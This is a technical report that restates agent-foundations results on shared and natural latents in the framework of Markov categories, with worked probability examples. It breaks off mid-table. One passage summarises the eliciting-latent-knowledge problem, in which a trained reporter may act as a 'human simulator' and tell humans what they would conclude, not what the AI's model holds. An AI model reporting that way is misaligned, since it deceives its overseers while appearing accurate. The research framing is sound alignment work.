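# Shared latent variables and abstractions restated in Markov categories

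## Two agents, one set of predictions, and an axiomatic form of probability

A latent variable is a quantity that is not directly observed but that a probabilistic model uses to explain data, such as a coin's unknown bias in a series of flips. Two models can assign the same probability to everything observable and still contain different latent variables. Agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment research that studies idealised reasoners mathematically, has theorems on when two such models must share a latent. The main ones are the natural latent theorems of John Wentworth and David Lorell. Sam Eisenstat's condensation theorems compare whole models.

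Markov categories, which come from a different field, are an axiomatic form of probability. They start from random processes and the ways of connecting them, whereas the usual foundation starts from sets and measures. The basic operations are running processes in sequence or in parallel, and copying or discarding values. Mathematicians have recovered much of probability theory from rules about these operations. Among these results, Rischel (2025), in *The Universal Property of Measure-Theoretic Probability*, lists Kolmogorov's zero–one law, de Finetti's theorem and a version of the law of large numbers.

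Restating the agent-foundations claims in these axioms can show which assumptions they depend on. Proofs in ordinary probability often leave assumptions unstated, such as the existence of conditional distributions, while a proof from the axioms has to list each assumption it uses. A claim that needs only the axioms also holds in settings unrelated to probability.

### Alice and Bob

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model is a joint distribution over two observables, X1 and X2, and a latent of the agent's own. The paper assumes that both agents assign the same probability P(X1 = x1, X2 = x2) to every pair of values. It also assumes that each latent is a mediator, meaning that X1 and X2 are independent given the latent in that agent's model, so the latent accounts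 for all the correlation between them. The agents must agree on how the observables are divided into X1 and X2, though they may disagree about any number of further observables. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has.

It is not obvious that she ever can. The philosopher W. V. Quine famously argued that models with identical testable predictions can differ completely inside. In practice, concepts do seem to converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have identified most of the candidate meanings. They also note that researchers find recognisably human concepts in neural networks and can graft parts of one network onto another. This evidence comes from people with similar brains and networks that probably had similar training, so the same may not hold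 for an agent built differently.

A closely related problem in AI alignment, called ontology identification, is to find what a concept from one model refers to inside another model. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose designers want it to make as much diamond as possible. The agent considers every program that could generate its sensory data and favours those that predict best. Its designers understand the programs' output, because it has to match the signal from a webcam. But they have no general rule for calculating the number of diamonds in the world from a program that predicts well, even if the program contains an atomically detailed model of that world.

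Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn the difficulty into a training problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Its designers also train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but humans can supply reliable answers only in easy cases. Training might produce a direct translator, which reads its answer from the AI's own latent variables, or a human simulator, which works out what a human would conclude from the video. The two give identical answers on the training data but differ when a thief fools the camera, so the designers cannot use accuracy in training to select the honest one.

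The direct translator is based on an expectation that each variable in the human's model corresponds to some function of the variables in the AI's model. Alice likewise hopes that each variable in her model corresponds to some function of the variables in Bob's. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes a case where such a correspondence seems doubtful. A human who thinks in rigid objects can ask how many are in a bag, but an AI that models small parts moving continuously between wholes may have nothing in its model that determines the count.

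### A running example, and the claims to test

Let B, U and W be independent fair bits, and let X1 = (B, U) and X2 = (B, W). The observables X1 and X2 share only B. Of their sixteen pairs of values, the eight in which the two copies of B agree have probability 1/8 each, and the other eight have probability 0.

Suppose Alice's latent is X1 = (B, U) and Bob's is X2 = (B, W). Both are mediators. Conditioning on X1 makes it constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The same argument applies to X2. Both models make the same predictions, yet Alice's latent is not a function of Bob's, because U is independent of (B, W). So agreement on predictions doesn't guarantee that one agent's latent can be translated into the other's, even when both are mediators. If Alice uses B alone, her latent is the first coordinate of Bob's.

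B is distinctive because each observable alone is enough to compute it. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a "redund"; here it is called a *redundant latent*. In their example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may reveal the bicycle's colour. A latent that is both a mediator and redundant is a *natural latent*. They prove three results about these kinds of latent.

1. A mediator determines every redundant latent. Whatever X1 and X2 each suffice to compute, any mediator between them suffices to compute as well.
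2. Natural latents are unique up to relabelling. If two latents over the same observables are both natural, each is a function of the other.
3. Only natural latents guarantee translation. Alice can be sure that her mediator is a function of Bob's, for every mediator Bob could have, exactly when hers is natural.

The running example has enough structure to show how the conditions come apart:

| Latent | Mediator? | Redundant? | Determines B? |
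|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| (B, U) | yes | no | yes |
| (B, W) | yes | no | yes |
| (B + U mod 2, U) | yes | no | yes |
| U | no | no | no |
| a constant | no | yes | no |

Every mediator in the table determines B, as the first claim requires. In the fourth row, Bob's latent is the pair (B + U mod 2, U), and adding its two bits modulo 2 recovers B. But each bit alone is independent of B, so someone who searched Bob's model one bit at a time would find no trace of Alice's concept. The theorems guarantee that a translation exists but don't show how to find it, so they answer only part of the ontology identification problem.

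A second limit is that many distributions have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate, and for these they prove versions of the claims with error bounds.

### What a Markov category is

The definition has two layers. The first is a general language for processes, whether or not they involve probability. It consists of *objects*, which are the types that values can have, and *morphisms*, which are processes from one object to another. The notation f : X → Y means that f takes an input of type X and gives an output of type Y. The standard first example is FinStoch, whose objects are finite sets and whose morphisms are tables of conditional probabilities f(y|x) that sum to 1 over y for each x.

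Processes combine in two ways. If f : X → Y and g : Y → Z, their *composite* g ∘ f : X → Z runs f and feeds the result to g. In FinStoch this is the usual sum over the intermediate value:

(g ∘ f)(z|x) = Σ_y g(z|y) f(y|x).

Any f : A → X and g : B → Y can also run *side by side*, which gives f ⊗ g : A ⊗ B → X ⊗ Y. In FinStoch, A ⊗ B is the set of pairs and the probabilities multiply:

(f ⊗ g)(x, y|a, b) = f(x|a) g(y|b).

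Each object X has an identity process id_X that leaves its input unchanged, and a swap exchanges two values. There is also a unit object I, which in FinStoch is a one-element set. A morphism p : I → X has no input, so in FinStoch it is a probability distribution on X. In general, such a morphism is called a *state*. A state on X ⊗ Y is a joint distribution.

The second layer gives every object X two special morphisms, copy_X : X → X ⊗ X and del_X : X → I, for copying a value and discarding it. Category theorists draw all of this as string diagrams, with objects as wires and morphisms as boxes, and usually read them from bottom to top. Each diagram has an equivalent formula:

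| String diagram | Formula |
|---|---|
| Box f with box g above it on the same wire | g ∘ f |
| Boxes f and g next to each other on separate wires | f ⊗ g |
| A wire that forks, with one branch cut off, equals a plain wire | (del_X ⊗ id_X) ∘ copy_X = id_X |
| A fork with its branches crossed equals the fork | swap ∘ copy_X = copy_X |
| A fork whose left branch forks again equals one whose right branch does | (copy_X ⊗ id_X) ∘ copy_X = (id_X ⊗ copy_X) ∘ copy_X |
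| Copying two wires as a pair equals copying each and crossing the middle wires | copy_(X⊗Y) = (id_X ⊗ swap ⊗ id_Y) ∘ (copy_X ⊗ copy_Y) |
| A box whose output wire is cut off equals its input wire cut off | del_Y ∘ f = del_X, for every f : X → Y |

A *Markov category* is a category of processes in which all these equations hold. The last one is called the *naturality of discard*. In FinStoch it amounts to the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, as the category theory wiki nLab shows in its entry *Markov category*. Boduroğlu, McNeely and Wittrock (2024) explain in *Introduction to Categorical Probability* that deleting a process's output deletes the whole process. Alice or Bob can therefore add any number of variables computed from those already in the model, and the predictions stay the same as long as the new variables are discarded.

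A small calculation shows the machinery at work. Let f be a noisy wire that flips a bit with probability 1/4. Let g be a faulty detector that always reports 0 as 0 and reports 1 as 0 half the time. Write each as a matrix with one column per input and one row per output, in the order 0, 1. Composition is then matrix multiplication:

```
F = [ 3/4  1/4 ]    G = [ 1  1/2 ]    G F = [ 7/8  5/8 ]
    [ 1/4  3/4 ]        [ 0  1/2 ]          [ 1/8  3/8 ]
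```

For input 0, the wire delivers 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The detector therefore reports 0 with probability 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 7/8. Discarding is the row vector (1 1). Every column of these matrices sums to 1, so multiplying (1 1) by any of them gives (1 1) again.

Copying needs more care. Send 0 through the noisy wire and copy the result, and the two copies always agree. Copy 0 first and send each copy through its own noisy wire, and they may differ:

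| Process, on input 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy ∘ f | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |

The axioms do not require copying to commute with every process. If they did, no process would involve any randomness, and every joint state would be the product of its marginals, leaving no correlation for a latent to explain.

The running example fits in one line of this notation. Write 2 for the set {0, 1} and β : I → 2 for a fair bit. Let h = id ⊗ β : 2 → 2 ⊗ 2 be the process that passes its input through and puts a fresh fair bit beside it. The joint state of the observables is

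(h ⊗ h) ∘ copy ∘ β : I → X1 ⊗ X2.

Read from right to left, the line above means that we draw B, copy it, and add U to one copy and W to the other. Alice's full model, with latent B, includes a third copy of B. Discarding that copy gives back that line, by the third row of the table of diagrams.

Suppose Bob's latent is X1. He draws the pair (B, U), keeps it as his latent, outputs a copy of it as X1, and produces X2 by discarding U from another copy and applying h. With the latent discarded, his predictions are

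(id ⊗ (h ∘ (id ⊗ del))) ∘ copy ∘ h ∘ β.

Copying the pair means copying B and U separately, and discarding one copy of U leaves the other unchanged. This leaves two copies of B, with U beside one and a fresh bit beside the other, which is Alice's formula again. This derivation was worked out for this report and uses only the equations in the table. It doesn't require the bits to be fair or the sets to be finite, so the agents also agree in the counterpart of the example in any Markov category.

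### Other examples of Markov categories

Four more examples matter for testing the claims. The first is *Stoch*, whose objects are all measurable spaces and whose morphisms are Markov kernels. A Markov kernel from X to Y assigns a probability measure on Y to each point of X, in a measurable way. *Stoch* covers measure-theoretic probability in full generality, including spaces where some conditional distributions do not exist.

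*BorelStoch* keeps only the standard Borel spaces, which are either countable and discrete or have the same measurable structure as the real line. These spaces cover most of applied probability, and conditional distributions always exist on them.

In *Gauss*, a morphism from n real numbers to m real numbers applies a linear map and adds independent Gaussian noise. *Gauss* has no fair bits, but the running example still works with B, U and W as independent normal variables.

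In *SetMulti*, a morphism assigns to each input a non-empty set of possible outputs, without numerical probabilities. The running example becomes the list of the eight configurations in which the two copies of B agree.

The axioms of a Markov category are deliberately much too weak to single out ordinary probability, since they also hold in SetMulti, which is very different. Rischel shows that a modest list of further axioms does single out standard Borel probability. The additions include a fair coin flip (unique if it exists), countably infinite products, and conditions on how objects split into disjoint pieces. BorelStoch is the *initial* category of this kind, meaning that it maps into every other one in an essentially unique way that respects the structure.

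### Why use axioms at all

Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence and theorems on sufficient statistics*, gave these categories their present name and argued for their use. He calls the approach *synthetic* because, like Euclid's geometry, it gives rules for reasoning about objects without specifying what they are made of. An *analytic* theory builds its objects from concrete ingredients, as Descartes did when he turned points into coordinates. Fritz compares working directly with measure theory to programming in machine code.

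He offers four reasons. First, the approach gives a new understanding of familiar concepts, which he ranks as perhaps its least interesting benefit. Second, a theorem proved once holds in every category that satisfies the axioms. Third, proofs get shorter and more visual, although some of the difficulty moves into showing that a given category satisfies the axioms. Fourth, the theory is modular, because most results need only some of the axioms and apply wherever those hold. Modularity matters most for the claims about Alice and Bob, since we can check which assumption each claim needs.

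Fritz does not expect the formalism to have reached its final form, and he writes that some technical details in his definitions "will almost surely be subject to revision". Revisions would not invalidate theorems proved from the current definitions, but they could change whether a restatement of someone else's claim matches what that person meant.

Several people seem to have arrived at much the same basic structure without knowing of each other's work, which is some reassurance that it is not arbitrary. According to nLab, F. William Lawvere described the category of Markov kernels in unpublished notes in 1962, and Nikolai Chentsov studied it independently in Russian in 1965. Michèle Giry showed in 1982 how to derive it from the operation that takes a space to the space of probability measures on it. Peter Golubtsov seems to have been the first to use copying and discarding in probability,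 in 1999, under the name "information transformers". Brendan Fong used similar structure for Bayesian networks in his 2012 master's thesis. Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs, and then Fritz, developed the present axioms. Cho and Jacobs called the categories that satisfy them affine CD-categories ("CD" for copy and discard).

### Two literatures that barely touch

Agent-foundations researchers also use diagrams to prove results. In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) take a fixed joint distribution, state its properties as Bayesian networks (graphs whose arrows record how the distribution factors), and give rules for deriving new graphs from old ones. The post ends with a precursor of the first claim, in which two agents use different latents for the same observables. The method clearly resembles string diagrams, but little more than the comments under that post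 connects the two literatures.

Around the end of 2024 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked there whether the rules have a category-theoretic explanation. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that he had heard a Bayesian network described as "just" a structure-preserving map into a category of Markov kernels. Kosoy thought that seemed right but also wanted a derivation in which equations between string diagrams, in an arbitrary Markov category, imply the equations in the rules. Some months later a commenter called Lorxus described starting this project in 2024 at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and said it was "going slowly". The main result Lorxus reported was that the rule of joint independence follows from its premises by ordinary manipulation of string diagrams. Lorxus suspected that the rules for merging two graphs into one would need something further.

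Under the joint independence rule, three variables are jointly independent if each is independent of the other two taken together. To check this, let ω be the joint state, with marginals ω1, ω2, ω3 and ω23. Since the first variable is independent of the other two, ω = ω1 ⊗ ω23. Since the second is independent of the other two, discarding the first gives ω23 = ω2 ⊗ ω3. Hence ω = ω1 ⊗ ω2 ⊗ ω3. This proof, worked out here, doesn't need the third premise. It uses only discarding, so the rule holds in every Markov category.

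Other rules hold less generally. Kosoy pointed out that fewer rules may hold for string diagrams than for Bayesian networks, and the rule for re-rooting a chain is an example. If X1 influences X2 and X2 influences X3, Wentworth and Lorell allow the same distribution to be written with X3 as the starting point and the arrows reversed. In a Markov category, this requires morphisms from X3 to X2 and from X2 to X1 that give the right joint states. Bayes' rule supplies these morphisms for finite sets, but they can fail to exist in Stoch, so re-rooting needs an extra assumption there.

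## Conditional independence and mediation

In a Markov category, a claim that a latent mediates is a claim about how an agent's joint state can be built. Alice's model is a state ω on Λ ⊗ X1 ⊗ X2, where Λ is her latent. Her latent *mediates* between X1 and X2 if there are a state p : I → Λ and morphisms f1 : Λ → X1 and f2 : Λ → X2 such that

ω = (id ⊗ f1 ⊗ f2) ∘ copy³ ∘ p.

Here copy³ makes three copies of its input. The model draws a value of the latent, keeps one copy, and feeds the other two to separate processes that produce X1 and X2, so the latent is the only connection between the observables.

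Fritz uses the same factorisation to define conditional independence, written X1 ⊥ X2 | Λ. He also has a shorthand that looks like ordinary probability:

ω(ℓ, x1, x2) = f1(x1|ℓ) f2(x2|ℓ) p(ℓ).

In FinStoch the letters stand for values and the equation relates numbers. In other Markov categories the letters only record which wire goes where.

Wentworth and Lorell express mediation as a Bayesian network with arrows from Λ to X1 and X2, which means P(Λ, X1, X2) = P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ). This factorization matches the categorical formula, but Wentworth and Lorell assume that the joint distribution has conditional distributions P(X1|Λ) and P(X2|Λ), whereas the categorical definition requires that morphisms f1 and f2 exist. If they do, discarding outputs shows that p is the marginal of ω on the latent and that each f reproduces the joint state of the latent and its observable. The definitions agree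 on finite sets but not on all measurable spaces.

The outputs of a morphism f : Λ → X1 ⊗ X2 are independent given its *input* if f = (f1 ⊗ f2) ∘ copy, which Fritz writes X1 ⊥ X2 || Λ. In FinStoch this is stricter than mediation, because the outputs must be independent for every input, including those with probability 0 under p. If Alice's latent had a value that never occurred, her process could produce correlated observables from that value and the latent would still be a mediator.

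### A bit seen through two noisy channels

The running example has a latent that each observable reveals exactly. For contrast, let L be a fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be the outputs of two separate channels that each flip L with probability 0.1. Then

P(0, 0) = 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.41,
P(0, 1) = 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09.

By symmetry, P(1, 1) = 0.41 and P(1, 0) = 0.09. Each observable alone is a fair bit, so all four joint probabilities would be 0.25 if the observables were independent. Given L = 0, the four probabilities are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which factor as 0.9 × 0.9, 0.9 × 0.1, 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1, so L mediates.

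Many other latents produce the same table. Suppose Bob also starts from a fair bit, but his channels flip it with probabilities a and b. His observables agree with probability

(1 − a)(1 − b) + ab = ½ + ½(1 − 2a)(1 − 2b),

so his predictions match Alice's whenever (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = 0.64. Alice's choice is a = b = 0.1. Another solution is a = 0 and b = 0.18, where Bob's latent is X1 itself and X2 is a noisy copy of it. There is a continuum of solutions in between, and no data about X1 and X2 can tell them apart.

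The example also shows that mediation depends on the category. In SetMulti, a latent mediates if, given any of its possible values, every possible value of X1 can occur with every possible value of X2. All four pairs of bits are possible in the example, so a constant latent mediates once we forget the probabilities.

### Conditionals, and where they exist

When Bob uses X1 as his latent, he needs a channel from X1 to X2. In finite probability he gets it by division: P(X2 = 0 | X1 = 0) = 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The general notion is a *conditional*. Let ω be a state on X ⊗ Y with marginal ω_X on X. A conditional of Y given X is a morphism c : X → Y with

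ω = (id ⊗ c) ∘ copy ∘ ω_X, or in shorthand ω(x, y) = c(y|x) ω_X(x).

A Markov category *has conditionals* if every morphism f : A → X ⊗ Y factors into its marginal on X and a conditional for Y given X and the input A: f(x, y|a) = c(y|x, a) f(x|a).

FinStoch has conditionals, but they are not always unique, because where ω_X(x) = 0 the equation holds for any distribution c(y|x). Any two conditionals of ω are still equal *almost surely*, meaning that if we copy ω_X and apply either one to the second copy, we get the same joint state. Uniqueness would be too strong a requirement, since Fritz proves that if a category has conditionals and they are always unique, then any two morphisms with the same source and target are equal.

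BorelStoch also has conditionals. The difficulty is that c must depend measurably on the extra input a, and Fritz gets this dependence from a theorem of Bogachev and Malofeev. In Gauss, a conditional is a linear regression. If X1 = L + N1 and X2 = L + N2, where L, N1 and N2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then the conditional of X2 given X1 multiplies X1 by ½ and adds noise of variance 3/2. *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022) adds SetMulti to the categories with conditionals. There, given x, the possible values of Y are those y for which the pair (x, y) is possible.

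Conditionals may not exist, even on finite sets, if we allow negative probabilities. Fritz notes that matrices of real numbers whose columns sum to 1 form a Markov category without conditionals. For example, let ω(0, 0) = ½, ω(0, 1) = −½ and ω(1, 0) = ω(1, 1) = ½. A conditional c would have to satisfy c(y|0) ω_X(0) = ω(0, y) for each y, but this is impossible because ω_X(0) = ½ − ½ = 0, while ω(0, 0) and ω(0, 1) are nonzero.

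### Why Stoch lacks conditionals

Stoch allows no negative probabilities, so its failure has a different cause. It occurs when X and Y record the same point, but X's sigma-algebra is too coarse to include some of Y's events. The following example uses a standard construction from measure theory, with the calculation done for this report.

Take a subset S of [0, 1] so irregular that neither S nor its complement fits inside a Borel set of length less than 1. (The axiom of choice provides such sets.) Let X1 be [0, 1] with its Borel sets as events. Let X2 be the same interval with S added as an event. Every event of X2 then has the form (B ∩ S) ∪ (C \ S) for Borel sets B and C, and we can give it the probability

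μ((B ∩ S) ∪ (C \ S)) = ½ (length of B + length of C).

The measure μ agrees with ordinary length on Borel sets, gives S probability ½, and makes S independent of every Borel set. X1 and X2 both equal a single point drawn from μ.

Suppose c : X1 → X2 were a conditional. Both outputs are the same point, so for almost every x the distribution c(·|x) must put all its weight on x. But S is independent of every event of X1, so for almost every x, c(·|x) must also give S probability ½. A distribution concentrated on one point gives S probability 0 or 1, so no such c exists.

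In the other direction, the conditional of X1 given X2 exists. It is the identity map, which is measurable because every event of X1 is also an event of X2.

### When an observable mediates

Wentworth and Lorell observe that X1 "trivially mediates" between X1 and X2. That holds in finite probability, but in a Markov category it needs an argument. If Bob's latent is a copy of X1, his full state is (copy ⊗ id) ∘ ω, where ω is the joint state of the observables. Suppose this latent mediates, so that there are morphisms f1 and f2 as in the definition. Discarding the output of f1 leaves

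ω = (id ⊗ f2) ∘ copy ∘ ω_X1,

which says that f2 is a conditional of X2 given X1. Conversely, if c is a conditional of X2 given X1, then f1 = id and f2 = c satisfy the definition. So X1 mediates between X1 and X2 exactly when X2 has a conditional given X1. Fritz and Klingler record essentially the same fact when they note that a variable is independent of *nothing* given Z exactly when it has a conditional given Z.

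In the Stoch example, then, X2 is a mediator and X1 is not. Bob always has some mediator, because the pair (X1, X2) is one in every Markov category, with f1 discarding X2 and f2 discarding X1. In the earlier example with the bits B, U and W, X1 also mediates in every Markov category, because we could write the conditional explicitly. But the theorem that only natural latents guarantee translation uses X1 and X2 as mediators for arbitrary observables, so it needs the same assumption.

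Textbook measure theory usually defines conditional independence in a way that avoids this. It asks that, for every event S about X1 and every event T about X2,

E[1_S 1_T | Λ] = E[1_S | Λ] · E[1_T | Λ],

where 1_S is 1 if S happens and 0 otherwise, and E[· | Λ] is the expectation given the latent. If Λ = X1, the value of 1_S is already known and comes outside the expectation. Both sides equal 1_S · E[1_T | X1], so X1 always mediates, even in the example above.

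Conditional expectations always exist because each one concerns a single event and may be wrong on a set of probability 0. A conditional has to combine them into one probability distribution for each x. Each event has its own exceptional set, and with uncountably many events, these sets together can contain almost every x.

The categorical definition seems closer to what a generative model should provide, which is a process that produces each observable from the latent. Under this definition, some of Bob's mediators no longer qualify on badly behaved spaces. Fritz conjectures that there is another Markov category for measure-theoretic probability in which conditionals always exist and are given by conditional expectations. The choice makes no difference for standard Borel spaces.

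### The semigraphoid rules

Proofs about latents often derive one conditional independence from another without returning to the joint distribution. The *semigraphoid rules* are the usual tools for this:

| Rule | If | Then | Holds in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A ⊥ B \| C | B ⊥ A \| C | every Markov category |
| Decomposition | (A, D) ⊥ B \| C | A ⊥ B \| C | every Markov category |
| Contraction | A ⊥ B \| (C, D) and A ⊥ D \| C | A ⊥ (B, D) \| C | every Markov category |
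| Weak union | (A, D) ⊥ B \| C | A ⊥ B \| (C, D) | Markov categories with conditionals |

Fritz proves all four properties. The proof of symmetry swaps two wires, and the proof of decomposition discards one. For contraction, the second premise gives separate processes that produce A and D from C, and the first gives a process that produces B from C and D. Running that process after the one for D produces (B, D) from C without using A, which is the required conclusion.

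Weak union is the only one of the four rules that moves a variable into the conditioning set, so it needs a new morphism, a conditional c of A given (C, D). The premise says that B comes from C alone, by a process separate from the one that produces A and D. We can therefore draw C and D together, produce A with c, and produce B from C. This is the factorisation that A ⊥ B | (C, D) requires. The argument is a small variation on Fritz's, worked out here. It uses conditionals only for joint states, whereas his proof conditions a morphism that has an input.

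Any proof of weak union must assume that conditionals exist. If B and C are both the unit object, which carries no information, then the premise of weak union holds for every joint state of A and D, and the conclusion is that A has a conditional given D. So weak union holds for all states exactly when every joint state has conditionals. It fails in Stoch because some joint states there don't have them.

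Weak union lets an agent add part of an observable to a latent mediator. If Λ mediates between (A, D) and X2, then (Λ, D) mediates between A and X2. Another rule, intersection, is relevant to when a shared latent exists, but it can fail even for finite distributions.

Conditionals also allow two models to be combined. Suppose Alice has a joint state of her latent and the observables, Bob has a joint state of his latent and the observables, and the two states have the same marginal on the observables. Fritz shows that in a category with conditionals, exactly one joint state of both latents and the observables has these two states as marginals and makes the latents independent given the observables. Following Dawid and Studený, he calls it the *conditional product*. The worked proof in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* assumes this independence, meaning that the agents' latents are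 related only through the observables they share.

### The graph rules, one at a time

The rules in that post are about Bayesian networks. In a Markov category, a state satisfies a directed acyclic graph if we can build the state from one box per node, where each box takes copies of the node's parents and outputs the node's variable. An arrow permits a dependence but doesn't require one, so a state in which all the variables are independent satisfies every graph on them.

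**The Frankenstein rule** combines graphs. If a distribution satisfies two graphs, and some ordering of the variables puts parents before children in both, then we may choose each variable's incoming arrows from either graph. Suppose, for example, that a distribution of X1, X2 and X3 satisfies both of these graphs:

- X1 is the only parent of X2 and the only parent of X3.
- X2 has no parents, and X3 has both X1 and X2 as parents.

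We can take the arrows into X3 from the first graph and those into X2 from the second. In the resulting graph, X1 points to X3 and X2 has no arrows, so X2 is independent of X1 and X3.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the rule by adding up relative entropies, since they also want error bounds. The exact rule has a shorter proof, worked out here, that applies in every Markov category. We list the variables in an order consistent with both graphs and let ω_k be the marginal state of the first k. If we discard all the later variables, their boxes disappear one by one, starting from the last, so applying the k-th box to copies of its inputs in ω_(k−1) gives ω_k. This holds for both graphs with the same ω_(k−1) and ω_k, so we can use either graph's box at each step and still end at the full state ω.

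The exact Frankenstein rule needs only ordinary manipulation of string diagrams, contrary to Lorxus's suspicion about the merging rules. It doesn't need conditionals, because the two original graphs already supply every box.

**Factorisation transfer** is the rule that if Q satisfies a graph and P is close to Q, then P approximately satisfies the graph. With no error allowed, P equals Q, and the rule reduces to the fact that equal states have the same factorisations. A more useful version needs a measure of distance between states, which the axioms of a Markov category do not include.

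**The bookkeeping rule** is similar. In its unified form it says that if every distribution that satisfies one graph also satisfies another, then moving from the first to the second never increases the error. Without errors the conclusion merely repeats the premise. The real content is in which graphs imply which others, and that can vary from one category to another:

| Move | How it works with boxes | Extra assumption |
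|---|---|---|
| Add an arrow | The box takes one more input and discards it | none |
| Merge two nodes, if this creates no loop | One box runs both processes and outputs the pair | none |
| Reverse X → Y, where neither has other parents | Y gets its marginal state, and X gets a conditional given Y | X has a conditional given Y |

The original post also allowed reordering any group of fully connected nodes. A later correction limits this to groups with no incoming arrows. Without that limit, the chain A → X → Y could become A → X ← Y, which would wrongly imply that A is independent of Y.

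**Reversing an arrow** means applying Bayes' rule. For the noisy bit, the conditional of L given X1 flips X1 with probability 0.1, because the joint state of L and X1 is symmetric. The fork X1 ← L → X2 can therefore be rewritten as the chain X1 → L → X2. Composing the chain's two channels gives 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, the same probability of agreement as before. In the Stoch example, the arrow in the valid graph X2 → X1 cannot be reversed.

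Re-rooting a chain reverses its arrows one at a time, so it works wherever joint states have conditionals. Re-rooting also requires conditionals, because for any joint state of X and Y, the pair (X, Y) determines Y, and so the graph (X, Y) → Y always holds. Reversing that arrow gives a conditional of the pair given Y, and discarding its second output gives a conditional of X given Y. So re-rooting and weak union are equivalent assumptions about a Markov category.

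Conditioning remains awkward to combine with other operations, because it rescales probabilities to sum to 1 again. In *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, Jacobs, Széles and Stein draw this rescaling as a special box in the string diagram and add a rule for removing such boxes.

### Reading independence from a diagram

The remaining bookkeeping move reads conditional independences off a graph. The classical test, *d-separation*, inspects every path between two variables and treats a path differently according to the directions of its arrows. Fritz and Klingler replace it with a test on string diagrams, based on an idea of Rob Spekkens. To check whether Z separates X from Y:

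1. Discard every output other than X, Y and Z, and remove any box whose outputs all go unused.
2. Cut the wires that carry Z.
3. See whether X and Y are still connected.

In the fork X1 ← L → X2, cutting L leaves X1 and X2 unconnected, so L separates them. The same is true of a chain with L in the middle.

The classical test needs a special clause for a *collider*, a vertex where two arrows meet. Let U and V be independent fair bits and let S be their sum modulo 2, so that the graph is U → S ← V. If we ask about U and V alone, step 1 discards S, its box disappears, and nothing connects U to V. If we ask about U and V given S, the box has to stay. Cutting its output wire leaves U and V connected through the box, so S does not separate them. This is the right answer, since anyone who knows S can compute V from U. Here the naturality of discard handles colliders without a special clause. Fritz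 and Klingler prove that the two tests agree on every directed acyclic graph.

Their main theorem connects the diagram to the state. Suppose the category has conditionals, every variable in the diagram is an output, and no box occurs twice. Then three statements about a state are equivalent:

- The state can be built according to the diagram.
- Whenever Z separates X from Y in the diagram, the state satisfies X ⊥ Y | Z.
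- The outputs of each box are independent of everything not downstream of that box, given the box's inputs.

The theorem covers finite, standard Borel and Gaussian probability, as well as many-valued functions between sets. Only the step from the first statement to the second uses conditionals. In Stoch, a state with the right independences can therefore still be built according to the diagram, but a state built that way may lack some of them. For example, the state in the Stoch example satisfies the graph X2 → X1, but X2 has no conditional given X1, so even the usually trivial independence of X2 from the empty set of variables given X1 fails.

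### How much of the request this meets

The d-separation theorem partly provides the categorical derivation that Kosoy wanted, because it gives a general method, in categories with conditionals, for showing that several graphs together imply a new one. We read off the independences of each graph, combine them with the semigraphoid rules, and check whether each variable in the new graph is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. If so, the state satisfies the new graph.

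The method can miss valid rules. Milan Studený found implications between conditional independences that hold in ordinary probability but do not follow from the semigraphoid rules. Fritz leaves open whether these implications hold in general Markov categories. The method therefore does not settle Kosoy's separate question of whether all valid inferences between Bayesian networks can be classified.

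Another gap concerns repeated processes. When Alice models a series of coin flips, she uses the same box for every flip, with the coin's bias as its input. She cannot use independence alone to express that two boxes are the same. Fritz and Klingler prove that a state built from repeated boxes still has the independences that the diagram implies, but they leave open how to extend the full equivalence to such models.

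Alice's full model meets the requirement that every variable be an output, because her latent is one of the outputs. If she discards the latent, the independences implied by the diagram still hold among the observables, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a state with those independences could have come from a model of that shape.

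## What it means for a latent to be a function of an observable

A redundant latent is one that each observable determines by itself. On finite sets, one function computes the latent's value from the value of X1, and another computes it from the value of X2. The objects of a Markov category need not have values, so a general definition can use only copying, discarding and composition.

### Processes without randomness

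As the noisy wire showed, copying a random output differs from running the process twice on copies of the input. If a process involves no randomness, the two procedures should have the same result. Fritz accordingly defines a morphism f : X → Y to be *deterministic* if

copy_Y ∘ f = (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy_X.

In FinStoch, a deterministic f satisfies f(y|x) = f(y|x)², because the probability that both outputs equal y must be the same whether we copy the output of f or apply f independently to two copies of x. Every entry is therefore 0 or 1, and f is an ordinary function. The deterministic morphisms of BorelStoch are the measurable functions. In Gauss they are the linear maps, possibly plus a constant, with no noise. In SetMulti they are the maps that allow exactly one output for each input.

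In Stoch, a state is deterministic when every event has probability 0 or 1, which is weaker than having a definite value. For example, on an uncountable set whose only events are the countable subsets and their complements, we can give each countable subset probability 0 and each complement probability 1. This state is deterministic, but every single point has probability 0.

For comparing Alice's and Bob's models, determinism is also too strict, because it constrains a process on inputs that never occur. In the running example, consider a process that reads both observables and reports B, but flips a fair coin if the two copies of B disagree:

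| Input | Probability of the input | Reports 0 | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies are 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
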